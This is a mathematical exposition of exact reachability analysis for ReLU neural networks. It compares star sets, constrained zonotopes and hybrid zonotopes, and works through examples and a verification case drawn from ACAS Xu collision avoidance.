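# Constrained and hybrid zonotopes for exact reachability of ReLU neural networks

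## ReLU networks, their reachable sets and the pieces these consist of

Exact reachability analysis computes the set of all outputs that a neural network can produce from a given set of inputs. Engineers want this set when a network controls or advises a system, such as an aircraft, in which one bad output can do damage. Tests can cover only finitely many of the infinitely many possible inputs. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. For a network built on ReLUs, the exact output set is a finite collection of convex, flat-sided pieces. A constrained zonotope describes one such piece algebraically. A hybrid zonotope, which has additional variables with only two possible values, describes the whole collection in one object.

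### The network and the safety question

In a feed-forward network, numbers pass one way through a fixed sequence of layers. Write $h_0 = x$ for the input. Each hidden layer $i = 1, \dots, L$ computes

$$z_i = W_i h_{i-1} + b_i, \qquad h_i = \max(0, z_i),$$

where the maximum acts on each entry separately, and the output layer is affine (a linear map plus a constant): $y = W_{L+1} h_L + b_{L+1}$. Training chooses the weight matrices $W_i$ and the bias vectors $b_i$; for verification they are constants. Each entry of $h_i$ is the output of one hidden neuron, and the matching entry of $z_i$ is that neuron's pre-activation. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) has the same definition. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, put a ReLU on the last layer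 too, which only adds one more step of a kind the hidden layers already need.

Let $f$ be the function computed by the whole network. For an input set $X$, the reachable set is $f(X) = \{f(x) : x \in X\}$. Here $X$ is a polytope, a bounded convex set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Safety verification checks whether $f(X)$ intersects a set $U$ of unsafe outputs. The network is safe on $X$ exactly when $f(X) \cap U = \emptyset$. Specifications in the yearly competition of verification tools likewise describe counterexamples, and a tool proves a property by showing that none exist (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

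A typical instance comes from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose 45 networks replace a lookup table of several gigabytes. Bak (2020), in *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, describes networks with 300 neurons in six layers, five inputs for the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and five output scores, one for each possible advisory. The network chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Under one property, it must command a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and closing in. The input set $X$ is a five-dimensional box, and the unsafe set $U$ consists of the outputs whose "clear of conflict" score is no higher than any of the four turning scores. These conditions are four linear inequalities, so $U$ has flat sides, as $X$ does.

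### Why the reachable set comes in pieces

A neuron with pre-activation $z$ is active when $z \ge 0$, in which case it outputs $z$, and inactive when $z \le 0$, in which case it outputs 0. Both labels apply at $z = 0$, but the output is 0 either way. The activation pattern of an input records which neurons are active and which are inactive.

Now fix a pattern. For each hidden layer, let $D_i$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. On inputs with this pattern $h_i = D_i z_i$, and the maximum has vanished from the formula:

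$$f(x) = W_{L+1} D_L \big( W_L \cdots D_1 (W_1 x + b_1) \cdots + b_L \big) + b_{L+1}.$$

This is an affine function of $x$. The inputs that have the pattern are also easy to describe. They satisfy $(I - 2D_i)\, z_i \le 0$ in every layer, which is shorthand for "$z \ge 0$ where active, $z \le 0$ where inactive". In the first layer $z_1$ is affine in $x$, so these are linear inequalities in $x$; with $D_1$ fixed, $z_2$ is affine in $x$ as well, and so on through the network. The inputs in $X$ with pattern $\delta$ therefore form a polytope $X_\delta$, possibly an empty one, and an affine map $f_\delta$ sends that polytope to another polytope. Every input has at least one pattern, and $N$ hidden neurons allow $2^N$ patterns, so

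$$f(X) = \bigcup_{\delta \in \{0,1\}^N} f_\delta(X_\delta).$$

Xiang and colleagues proved that a ReLU layer maps a union of polyhedra (which, unlike polytopes, may be unbounded) to another such union. The result is usually non-convex. The on-off patterns divide the input set $X$ into regions, and *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) treats each region's pattern as its binary code.

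The pieces can have different dimensions. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), a survey of verification methods, illustrates this with a layer of two neurons whose pre-activations fill a region of the plane. ReLU leaves the part in the first quadrant unchanged, flattens the parts in the second and fourth quadrants into line segments on the axes, and maps the part in the third quadrant to the origin.

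### A running example

The smallest network that shows all this has one input $x \in [-1, 1]$, two hidden neurons $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the output $(h_1, h_2)$. In the notation above, $W_1$ is the column $(1, -1)^\top$, $W_2$ is the identity and the biases are zero. The pre-activations $(x, -x)$ form the segment from $(-1, 1)$ to $(1, -1)$, which passes through the origin. ReLU maps the half in the second quadrant to the segment from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$, and the half in the fourth quadrant to the segment from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$. The reachable set is the L-shaped union of these two segments.

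Two neurons give four patterns.

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Inputs with this pattern | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | $0 \le x \le 1$ | $(x, 0)$, the horizontal segment |
| inactive | active | $-1 \le x \le 0$ | $(0, -x)$, the vertical segment |
| active | active | $x = 0$ only | $(0, 0)$ |
| inactive | inactive | $x = 0$ only | $(0, 0)$ |

Both neurons are active only if $x \ge 0$ and $-x \ge 0$, which leaves $x = 0$, and both are inactive only at the same point. These two patterns add nothing to the L, because its corner already belongs to both segments. They occur because the inequalities are closed. Some works count $z = 0$ only as active, and then the inactive pair never occurs. The advantage of closed inequalities is that every piece includes its boundary and so is a polytope.

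The L is not convex, because it contains $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ but no input produces their midpoint $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Polytopes are convex, so no single polytope, in any notation, can equal the L.

### Star sets and splitting

Exact methods need a notation for polytopes that survives many affine maps cheaply. Star sets (or stars) are the established choice. A star is the set

$$\{\, c + V\alpha \;:\; C\alpha \le d \,\},$$

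an affine image of variables $\alpha$ that satisfy linear inequalities. Here these inequalities always bound $\alpha$, and with that restriction stars describe the same sets as constrained zonotopes. An affine map $x \mapsto Wx + b$ changes $c$ to $Wc + b$ and $V$ to $WV$, and leaves the inequalities alone. Cutting the star with a half-space $g^\top x \le e$ adds one row, $(g^\top V)\alpha \le e - g^\top c$, and leaves $c$ and $V$ alone. The same affine map is much dearer for a polytope stored as inequalities on $x$ itself. The implementation that Liu and colleagues describe converts such a polytope to its list of corners, moves the corners and converts back.

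Finding the range of a neuron over a star takes linear programming. A linear program (LP) is the problem of finding the smallest or largest value of a linear function over real variables that satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Algorithms can solve LPs in polynomial time. A solver also detects when no values satisfy the constraints, so it can test whether a star is empty.

Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025) set out the exact algorithm in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*. The algorithm applies the layer's affine map to the star and then handles the neurons one by one. For neuron $j$, two LPs give the lower bound $l$ and the upper bound $u$ of its pre-activation. If $l \ge 0$, the star passes unchanged. If $u \le 0$, the algorithm sets coordinate $j$ to zero by zeroing entry $j$ of $c$ and row $j$ of $V$. If $l < 0 < u$,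 it cuts the star in two along $z_j = 0$, sets coordinate $j$ to zero in the negative part and leaves the other part unchanged. Both parts then go on to the next neuron.

A neuron whose pre-activation takes both signs over the input set is unstable, and only unstable neurons can cause a split. In the running example both neurons are unstable, since $x$ and $-x$ each range over $[-1, 1]$. The first neuron splits the input set into $x \le 0$ and $x \ge 0$. The second neuron is active throughout the first half, where $-x$ lies in $[0, 1]$, and inactive throughout the other, so neither half splits again. The algorithm returns two stars, which are the two arms of the L, and never builds the single-point pieces at the bottom of the table.

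For a deeper network, the output is a longer list of the same kind. The stars do not interact, so separate processor cores can handle them in parallel, which *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* lists among the method's strengths. Bak found that solving the LPs took most of the running time once he had removed needless copying from his tool. *Verification of piecewise deep neural networks* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021) avoids many of these LPs by using a faster estimate of the bounds.

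### Exact and over-approximate answers

An over-approximate method returns a larger set that contains $f(X)$. The network is safe if this set does not intersect $U$, but an intersection is inconclusive because it may lie entirely outside $f(X)$. Liu and colleagues call a method sound if the property holds whenever the method returns "holds", and complete if it also never returns "unknown" or reports a violation that does not exist. Exact reachability is both sound and complete, while over-approximation is only sound.

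Stars serve for both. The over-approximate variant refuses to split at an unstable neuron. It introduces a new variable $h$ for the neuron's output and requires only

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l},$$

a triangle that encloses the bent graph of the ReLU function. One star goes in and one comes out. In the running example $l = -1$ and $u = 1$ for both neurons, so $h_1 \le (x+1)/2$ and $h_2 \le (1-x)/2$. Adding these gives $h_1 + h_2 \le 1$, and the resulting star is the filled triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Suppose the unsafe outputs are those with $h_1 + h_2 \ge 1.5$. The triangle misses them and settles the matter. But if an output is unsafe when both $h_1$ and $h_2$ are at least 0.3, the triangle contains unsafe points such as $(0.4, 0.4)$ and the L contains none. Only the exact set proves safety there.

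NNV, a star-based toolbox, lets the user choose between exact, approximate and relaxed modes. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) present its latest version in *NNV3*. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) states that the exact set lies inside the approximate star, which lies inside the relaxed one. "Exact" refers to real arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues point out that a computer evaluates the network with finite precision, so a counterexample very close to the boundary of $U$ can count as valid on one implementation and not on another.

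One can answer a single yes-or-no question without computing the whole reachable set. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear bounds on the output and branches into cases to tighten them; NNV came fifth. An explicit exact set is worth computing when someone wants to answer several questions about it or use it in a further computation, as when a network controls a machine over many time steps.

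### How the pieces multiply

The choice between active and inactive is discrete, and the standard way to express such choices in optimization is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an LP in which some variables may take only discrete values, for example $-1$ or $1$. With one two-valued variable per neuron, a MILP can express a ReLU network exactly, given bounds on every pre-activation, which are available when the input set is bounded. Deciding whether a MILP has any solution is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

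*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs flaws in earlier proofs and shows that the reachability problem is itself NP-complete, whatever format represents the sets. The problem is to decide whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints leads to an output that satisfies given linear constraints. It is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The argument also shows that the difficulty lies in finding the right activation pattern among so many. Once the pattern is guessed, the remaining problem is a linear program, so reachability takes only polynomial time for networks with at most some fixed number of ReLU neurons.

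For methods that list the pieces, *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) puts the maximum for one layer of $n$ neurons at $2^n$ output sets per input set. Each output set enters the next layer and may split again, so the maximum for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network is $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Actual counts can be far lower. *Parallelizable reachability analysis algorithms for feed forward* (2019) reports exact reachable sets of ACAS Xu networks that consist of tens to hundreds of polyhedra. The count depends on the input set as well as the network, since a larger set crosses more of the boundaries where a neuron switches. Tumlin and colleagues still regard exact analysis as potentially intractable for large networks, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. For such cases they offer a sampling-based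 mode with probabilistic guarantees.

The number of pieces can grow exponentially even when the reachable set has a very simple structure. Place $k$ copies of the running example side by side, with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ that vary independently over $[-1, 1]$. The network has $2k$ hidden neurons, and its reachable set is the product of $k$ L-shapes. Each L has two arms, so the set has $2^k$ pieces, none of which contains another. With $k = 20$, forty neurons yield 1,048,576 stars, each with its own copy of the center, the generators and the inequalities. Describing the set as a product of L-shapes takes only twenty two-valued variables, one for each choice of arm. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a description of this kind exists for every fully connected feed-forward ReLU network. However, answering a question about the set can then require a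 solver to search through the values of those variables.

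## Constrained zonotopes and bounded star sets as the same polytopes

A notation for many pieces at once builds on a notation for a single piece, here the constrained zonotope. Constrained zonotopes restrict their variables with linear equations, where stars use linear inequalities, and each variable ranges from $-1$ to $1$. For bounded sets the two notations differ only in form, because both can express every polytope and a short calculation converts either one into the other.

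### Zonotopes and their symmetry

Constrained zonotopes extend an older family of sets. A zonotope is a set of the form

$$\langle G, c\rangle = \{\, G\xi + c \;:\; \|\xi\|_\infty \le 1 \,\},$$

where $\|\xi\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value among the entries of $\xi$, so that every entry lies in $[-1, 1]$. The entries of $\xi$ are the factors, the columns of $G$ are the generators, and $c$ is the center. To reach a point of the set, one starts at $c$ and moves along each generator by some multiple between $-1$ and $1$. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, describe a zonotope as the "shadow" of a hypercube that lives in a higher-dimensional space.

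Each arm of the L in the running example is a zonotope with one generator. The horizontal arm has center $(\tfrac12, 0)$ and generator $(\tfrac12, 0)$, and the vertical arm has center $(0, \tfrac12)$ and generator $(0, \tfrac12)$. The Minkowski sum $Z \oplus W$ of two sets is the set of all sums of a point in $Z$ and a point in $W$. For zonotopes, computing it requires only adding the centers and concatenating the generators. The sum of the two arms is therefore the unit square, with center $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and both generators.

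Zonotopes are symmetric about their centers, since replacing $\xi$ with $-\xi$ reflects a point through $c$. A triangle has no center of symmetry, so it is not a zonotope. In three or more dimensions, symmetry about the center is not enough, because every two-dimensional face must be symmetric too. An octahedron is symmetric about its center, but it is not a zonotope because its faces are triangles.

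Because of this symmetry, zonotopes are not closed under intersection, meaning that two zonotopes can intersect in a set that is not a zonotope. For example, the diamond $|x_1| + |x_2| \le 1$ is a zonotope with generators $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, but its intersection with the unit square is the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Exact analysis of a ReLU network has to cut sets wherever a neuron switches, and a method restricted to zonotopes would have to enclose most of the resulting parts in larger, symmetric sets.

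### Equations in the factors

Scott, Raimondo and colleagues (2016), in *Constrained zonotopes*, removed this limitation. They were working on state estimation and fault detection for control systems, where each measurement cuts down the set of possible states. Their constrained zonotope is the set

$$\langle G, c, A, b\rangle = \{\, G\xi + c \;:\; \|\xi\|_\infty \le 1,\; A\xi = b \,\}.$$

Below, $n$ is the dimension of the set, $n_g$ is the number of generators, and $n_c$ is the number of equations. When $n_c = 0$, the set is an ordinary zonotope.

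The equations cut a flat slice out of the hypercube of factors, and $G$ and $c$ map that slice to the final set. Scott and colleagues draw an example in which the plane $\xi_1 + \xi_2 + \xi_3 = -1$ cuts a three-dimensional cube. The slice is a triangle with corners $(1,-1,-1)$, $(-1,1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,1)$, which a matrix $G$ with two rows maps to a two-dimensional triangle.

Scott and colleagues proved that a set is a constrained zonotope if and only if it is a convex polytope. One direction is immediate, because a slice of a cube is a polytope and an affine map sends polytopes to polytopes. For the other direction, take a polytope $P = \{z : Hz \le k\}$. Since $P$ is bounded, it fits inside some box $\langle G, c\rangle$, and $Hz$ has a lower bound $\sigma$ on $P$. The points of $P$ are then exactly the points of the box for which $\sigma \le Hz \le k$. A number lies between $\sigma_i$ and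 $k_i$ exactly when it equals $\tfrac12(k_i + \sigma_i) + \tfrac12(k_i - \sigma_i)\eta_i$ for some $\eta_i$ in $[-1, 1]$. Each inequality thus becomes an equation with one additional factor:

$$P = \left\langle [\,G \;\; 0\,],\; c,\; \big[\,HG \;\; -\mathrm{diag}\big(\tfrac{k-\sigma}{2}\big)\,\big],\; \tfrac{k+\sigma}{2} - Hc \right\rangle.$$

The added factors $\eta_i$ are slack factors that measure how far a point is from each side of the polytope. Their generators are zero because these factors do not move the point.

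This construction turns every side of $P$ into an equation, but the equations restrict $\xi$ rather than $z$. A map that flattens the polytope, such as setting the output of an inactive neuron to zero, therefore changes only $G$ and $c$. Applying such a map can take exponential time when the polytope is given by inequalities on $z$.

Converting back to inequalities on $z$ takes a lot of computation. With the method of Scott and colleagues, the computation scales as $n_g \binom{n_g}{n + n_c - 1}$, which is already 775,200 for a five-dimensional set with 20 generators and 10 equations. According to *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes* (2024), existing exact methods work only in low dimensions. It is better to stay in factor form throughout, as reachability algorithms can.

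### From a star to a constrained zonotope

Take a star with $m$ variables, $p$ inequalities and a lower and upper bound on each variable:

$$\{\, c + V\alpha \;:\; C\alpha \le d,\; l \le \alpha \le u \,\}.$$

If the star has no explicit bounds $l$ and $u$, we can find them by solving $2m$ linear programs, one to minimize and one to maximize each variable.

The first step rescales the variables. Let $\mu = \tfrac12(l + u)$ be the midpoint of the bounds and $D = \mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12(u - l))$ the diagonal matrix of half-widths. As $\xi$ ranges over $[-1, 1]^m$, the vector $\alpha = \mu + D\xi$ covers the box between $l$ and $u$. The points of the star become $(c + V\mu) + VD\xi$, and inequality $i$ becomes $r_i \xi \le e_i$, where $r_i$ is row $i$ of $CD$ and $e_i$ is entry $i$ of $d - C\mu$.

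The second step turns this inequality into an equation. Within the box, $r_i\xi$ cannot fall below $-\sum_j |r_{ij}|$. On the star it therefore lies in an interval that ends at $e_i$ and has length

$$s_i = e_i + \sum_j |r_{ij}|.$$

A slack factor $\eta_i$ in $[-1, 1]$ covers this interval exactly if its coefficient is half the length:

$$r_i\,\xi + \frac{s_i}{2}\,\eta_i = e_i - \frac{s_i}{2}.$$

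At $\eta_i = -1$ the equation reads $r_i\xi = e_i$, so the point lies on the boundary of the inequality. At $\eta_i = 1$, $r_i\xi$ takes its lowest possible value. Raghuraman and Koeln (2020), in *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes*, prove the same formula for a zonotope that meets a single half-space. With all $p$ inequalities together, the star equals

$$\big\langle [\,VD \;\; 0\,],\; c + V\mu,\; [\,CD \;\; \mathrm{diag}(\tfrac{s}{2})\,],\; d - C\mu - \tfrac{s}{2} \big\rangle.$$

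So $m$ variables and $p$ inequalities, not counting the bounds, become $m + p$ generators and $p$ equations. The formula requires every $s_i$ to be at least zero. If some $s_i$ is negative, no point of the box satisfies inequality $i$ and the star is empty, but the formula can still produce a nonempty set, so an implementation has to check the sign of each $s_i$ first.

### From a constrained zonotope to a star

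Converting a constrained zonotope to a star needs no calculation. The factors become the star's variables, with $V = G$ and bounds $-1$ and $1$, and the equations $A\xi = b$ become the inequalities $A\xi \le b$ and $-A\xi \le -b$. The star has $n_g$ variables and $2n_c$ inequalities besides the bounds.

Converting a star to a constrained zonotope and back with these two methods makes the description longer, since a star with $m$ variables and $p$ inequalities becomes one with $m + p$ variables and $2p$ inequalities. Raghuraman and Koeln avoid the extra variables by solving the equations. Every solution of $A\xi = b$ has the form $\xi = \xi_0 + T\beta$, where $\xi_0$ is one particular solution and the columns of $T$ form a basis for the null space of $A$. If no equation is redundant, $\beta$ has $n_g - n_c$ entries, which equals $m$ for a converted star. The only remaining conditions are the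 bounds $-1 \le \xi_0 + T\beta \le 1$, which give $2n_g$ inequalities on $\beta$.

Raghuraman and Koeln use this change of variables to prove that a nonempty set is a constrained zonotope if and only if it is an AH-polytope, meaning an affine image of a polytope given by inequalities. "AH-polytope" is another name for a bounded star, and Vkhkryan (2024) mentions in *A Novel Reduction Method for Star Sets* that some authors use the two names interchangeably.

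Stars can also be unbounded. Vkhkryan shows that every convex polyhedron is a star, including half-lines such as $\{\alpha : \alpha \ge 0\}$. No constrained zonotope equals a half-line, because finitely many generators with factors in $[-1, 1]$ reach only a bounded distance from the center. This is why Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, call constrained zonotopes a special case of stars. This difference does not affect reachability from a polytope of inputs, since a ReLU network maps bounded sets to bounded sets.

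### The triangle, worked through

The triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ is the over-approximation of the L from the running example. As a star, it consists of the points $\alpha$ with $0 \le \alpha_1, \alpha_2 \le 1$ and $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le 1$. Here $V$ is the identity, $c$ is zero, $m = 2$ and $p = 1$.

Both variables have midpoint $\tfrac12$ and half-width $\tfrac12$. Substituting $\alpha = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12) + \tfrac12\xi$ turns the inequality into $\tfrac12\xi_1 + \tfrac12\xi_2 \le 0$, so $r = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $e = 0$. The interval length is $s = 0 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$, and the slack factor $\xi_3$ has coefficient $\tfrac12$. The equation is $\tfrac12\xi_1 + \tfrac12\xi_2 + \tfrac12\xi_3 = -\tfrac12$. Doubling it gives

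$$G = \begin{bmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad c = \begin{bmatrix} \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 \end{bmatrix}, \quad A = [\,1 \;\; 1 \;\; 1\,], \quad b = -1.$$

This is the slice of the cube that Scott and colleagues draw, but with a different map to the plane. This map sends the slice's three corners to the three corners of the triangle.

| Corner of the slice $(\xi_1, \xi_2, \xi_3)$ | Point $G\xi + c$ |
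|---|---|
| $(-1, -1, 1)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| $(1, -1, -1)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| $(-1, 1, -1)$ | $(0, 1)$ |

The slack factor $\xi_3$ equals $1 - 2(x_1 + x_2)$, so it is $1$ at the origin and falls to $-1$ on the slanted side. The point $(0.6, 0.6)$, which lies outside the triangle, would need $\xi_3 = -1.4$.

### Operations

Other notations for polytopes make some operations easy to compute and others very hard. With inequalities on $x$, intersecting two polytopes means listing both sets of inequalities, but a Minkowski sum can take time exponential in the dimension. With a list of corners, sums and linear maps are simple, but intersection is NP-hard. Scott and colleagues judge that both notations become very computationally demanding and numerically unstable above about five dimensions. Constrained zonotopes have closed formulas for all of these operations, which *Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis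 and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes* (2025) counts as a major advantage over other notations.

A linear map $R$ followed by a shift $t$ leaves the equations alone:

$$RZ + t = \langle RG,\; Rc + t,\; A,\; b\rangle.$$

This formula carries a set through a layer's weights and biases. The Minkowski sum keeps the equations of the two sets in separate blocks:

$$Z \oplus W = \left\langle [\,G_z \;\; G_w\,],\; c_z + c_w,\; \begin{bmatrix} A_z & 0 \\ 0 & A_w \end{bmatrix},\; \begin{bmatrix} b_z \\ b_w \end{bmatrix} \right\rangle.$$

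The blocks share no factors, so the sum treats its two operands as independent. That suits noise added to a signal, but for a network the sum can include values that the network cannot produce. For example, the sum of the two arms of the L is the unit square, which contains $(1, 1)$, although no input of the running example makes both hidden neurons output 1.

The generalized intersection of $Z$ and $Y$ under a matrix $R$ contains the points $z$ of $Z$ for which $Rz$ lies in $Y$. With $R$ equal to the identity, it is the ordinary intersection. The result uses the factors $\xi$ of $Z$ together with the factors $\eta$ of $Y$, all between $-1$ and $1$. Its points are $G_z\xi + c_z$, so the generators of $\eta$ are zero, and its equations are

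$$A_z\,\xi = b_z, \qquad A_y\,\eta = b_y, \qquad R\,(G_z\,\xi + c_z) = G_y\,\eta + c_y.$$

The last equation, which has one row for each row of $R$, ensures that $Rz$ also lies in $Y$. For the unit square and the diamond, the formula gives the triangle with four generators and two equations. This is one more of each than in the worked example, since the same polytope has many descriptions and some are longer than necessary.

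To intersect a constrained zonotope with a half-space $h^\top x \le f$, one repeats the slack calculation. Let $g_i$ be the generators and let $s = f - h^\top c + \sum_i |h^\top g_i|$. If $s \ge 0$, the intersection is

$$\left\langle [\,G \;\; 0\,],\; c,\; \begin{bmatrix} A & 0 \\ h^\top G & \tfrac{s}{2} \end{bmatrix},\; \begin{bmatrix} b \\ f - h^\top c - \tfrac{s}{2} \end{bmatrix} \right\rangle,$$

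and if $s < 0$ it is empty. When the set already lies entirely inside the half-space, the new generator and equation are useless, so Raghuraman and Koeln recommend testing for that case first.

All the growth in size is additive.

| Operation | Generators in the result | Equations in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map and shift | $n_g$ | $n_c$ |
| Minkowski sum | both counts added | both counts added |
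| Generalized intersection | both counts added | both counts added, plus one per row of $R$ |
| Half-space intersection | $n_g + 1$ | $n_c + 1$ |

Raghuraman and Koeln cite earlier work in which computing reachable sets was several orders of magnitude faster with constrained zonotopes than with inequalities on $x$.

### Emptiness and bounds

The formulas build sets without inspecting them. Whether a set is empty, or how far it extends in some direction, is a question for a linear program, as it is for a star. Scott and colleagues test for emptiness by looking for the smallest solution of the equations:

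$$\langle G, c, A, b\rangle \ne \emptyset \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \min\{\, \|\xi\|_\infty : A\xi = b \,\} \le 1.$$

Adding the equations $G\xi = z - c$ to the same program tests whether a point $z$ belongs to the set. Two LPs compute the range of $h^\top x$ over the set by minimizing and maximizing $h^\top(G\xi + c)$ subject to $A\xi = b$ and $\|\xi\|_\infty \le 1$. *Guaranteed methods based on constrained zonotopes for set-valued state estimation* (2019) points out that doing this for each coordinate axis gives the smallest enclosing box in $2n$ LPs.

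Bounding $h^\top x$ over an ordinary zonotope requires no LP, because its range is exactly the interval $h^\top c \pm \sum_i |h^\top g_i|$. For a constrained zonotope, this formula leaves out the equality constraints, so it gives only an outer estimate. For example, dropping the equation from the triangle leaves the unit square, where $x_1 + x_2$ ranges over $[0, 2]$, whereas the LPs give $[0, 1]$ on the triangle.

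In the running example, the emptiness test confirms that the triangle contains no unsafe outputs, which are those with $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.5$. Intersecting the triangle with this half-space adds a fourth factor and an equation which, multiplied by $-4$, is $2\xi_1 + 2\xi_2 - \xi_4 = 3$. The existing equation $\xi_1 + \xi_2 + \xi_3 = -1$ must still hold. With all factors in $[-1, 1]$, the new equation requires $\xi_1 + \xi_2 \ge 1$, but the existing one gives $\xi_1 + \xi_2 \le 0$. The LP returns $\tfrac53$ as the smallest possible $\|\xi\|_\infty$, which is greater than 1, so the intersection is empty.

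A test that needs less computation can sometimes replace the LP. Scott and colleagues solve each equation for one factor at a time and use the current intervals of the other factors to narrow that factor's interval. If an interval becomes empty, the set is empty. In the safety example, the first pass raises the lower bounds of $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ from $-1$ to $0$. In the second pass, the old equation leaves only $\xi_1 = \xi_2 = 0$, which contradicts the new one. The method can miss an empty set. Raghuraman and Koeln tried it on one constrained zonotope and 100 random hyperplanes, 39 of which did not meet the set, and it classified all 100 correctly. Only 13 cases needed more than one pass. The constrained zonotope was a polygon with three generators and one equation, so the result is weak evidence about the much larger sets that networks produce.

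### What each form makes convenient

Intersecting a star with a half-space adds one inequality and no variable, whereas a constrained zonotope also needs a new generator. Stars are therefore convenient for exact algorithms that cut a set at one neuron after another. Zhang and Xu carry such an algorithm over to constrained zonotopes with few changes.

Slack factors also enlarge the representation in the over-approximate method. A star gains one variable and three inequalities per unstable neuron, while Zhang and Xu's version gains four factors and three equations, consistent with the conversion rule. One of those equations only keeps the neuron's output nonnegative. Centering the output's factor on the range from 0 to $u$ would eliminate that equation and its slack factor for each neuron.

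Constrained zonotopes are more convenient for combining sets, because generalized intersection produces equations, which a star can only store as pairs of inequalities. The common range $[-1, 1]$ also lets any linear expression in the factors be bounded by the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, and both the slack formula and the interval test depend on such sums. Koller and colleagues mix the two forms by keeping the factors in $[-1, 1]$ but restricting them with inequalities, and note that slack variables translate between the versions. The LPs are equivalent, so a solver can determine the same things with any of these forms.

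Both forms preserve the link between inputs and outputs because linear maps do not change the underlying variables. Koller and colleagues use this link to work backwards from unsafe outputs. They express the condition that the output is unsafe as inequalities on the factors, then add these inequalities to the input set, which has the same factors. The remaining inputs include every unsafe one, so the verifier can ignore the others.

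*The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification* (Bak, Dohmen and colleagues, 2024) studies two kinds of star for which optimization reduces to minimum-cost flow, a network problem that has, in theory, faster algorithms than general linear programming. Hexatopes allow only inequalities of the form $\alpha_i - \alpha_j \le b$, while octatopes also allow $\pm\alpha_i \pm \alpha_j \le b$. Neither family can represent an arbitrary half-space cut exactly, so Bak and colleagues use them only to skip unnecessary LPs in the exact star algorithm. In their ACAS Xu test, the available flow solver took about eleven times as long per call as a commercial LP solver.

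Constrained zonotopes also have an extension that bounded stars in their usual form lack. *Hybrid zonotopes* (Bird, Pangborn and colleagues, 2021) restricts some of the factors to the values $-1$ and $1$ and keeps the same kinds of formulas for linear maps, sums and intersections.

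## Hybrid zonotopes as one description of many polytopes

A constrained zonotope is convex because every point on the straight line between two admissible choices of factors is itself an admissible choice. Bird and colleagues gave up this property by letting some of the factors take only the values $-1$ and $1$. Their hybrid zonotope $\langle G^c, G^b, c, A^c, A^b, b\rangle$ consists of all points

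$$z = c + G^c\xi^c + G^b\xi^b,$$

where every entry of $\xi^c$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, every entry of $\xi^b$ is either $-1$ or $1$, and the two vectors together satisfy the equations

$$A^c\xi^c + A^b\xi^b = b.$$

The entries of $\xi^c$ are the continuous factors and those of $\xi^b$ are the binary factors. The numbers of continuous factors $n_g$, binary factors $n_b$ and equations $n_c$ measure the size of the description. When $n_b = 0$, the set is a constrained zonotope.

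### What a binary factor does

Choose a value $\beta$ for the whole vector of binary factors. Then $G^b\beta$ and $A^b\beta$ are constants, and what remains is the constrained zonotope

$$Z_\beta = \langle G^c,\; c + G^b\beta,\; A^c,\; b - A^b\beta\rangle.$$

This constrained zonotope is called the leaf of $\beta$. The name comes from a binary tree in which each level fixes one more binary factor and the constrained zonotopes are at the ends of the branches.

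All leaves have the same continuous generators and the same matrix $A^c$, so a binary factor can affect a leaf in only two ways. Its column in $G^b$ shifts the center, and its column in $A^b$ shifts the right-hand side of the equations. The second shift moves the slice that the equations cut from the hypercube of continuous factors, which can change the slice's shape. If the equations have no solution in the hypercube, the leaf is empty.

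Bird and colleagues illustrate both effects with a triangle in the plane that has three generators and the equation $\xi_1 + \xi_2 + \xi_3 = 1$. They add three binary factors, whose generators are twice as long as the continuous ones. If the binary factors don't appear in the equation, the result is eight copies of the triangle with different centers. If each binary factor also appears in the equation with coefficient 1, the equation for a leaf becomes $\xi_1 + \xi_2 + \xi_3 = 1 - (\beta_1 + \beta_2 + \beta_3)$, and the leaves are no longer all copies of the same triangle.

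| Binary factors equal to $1$ | Right-hand side | Number of leaves | Shape of each leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| three | $-2$ | 1 | triangle |
| two | $0$ | 3 | hexagon |
| one | $2$ | 3 | triangle |
| none | $4$ | 1 | empty |

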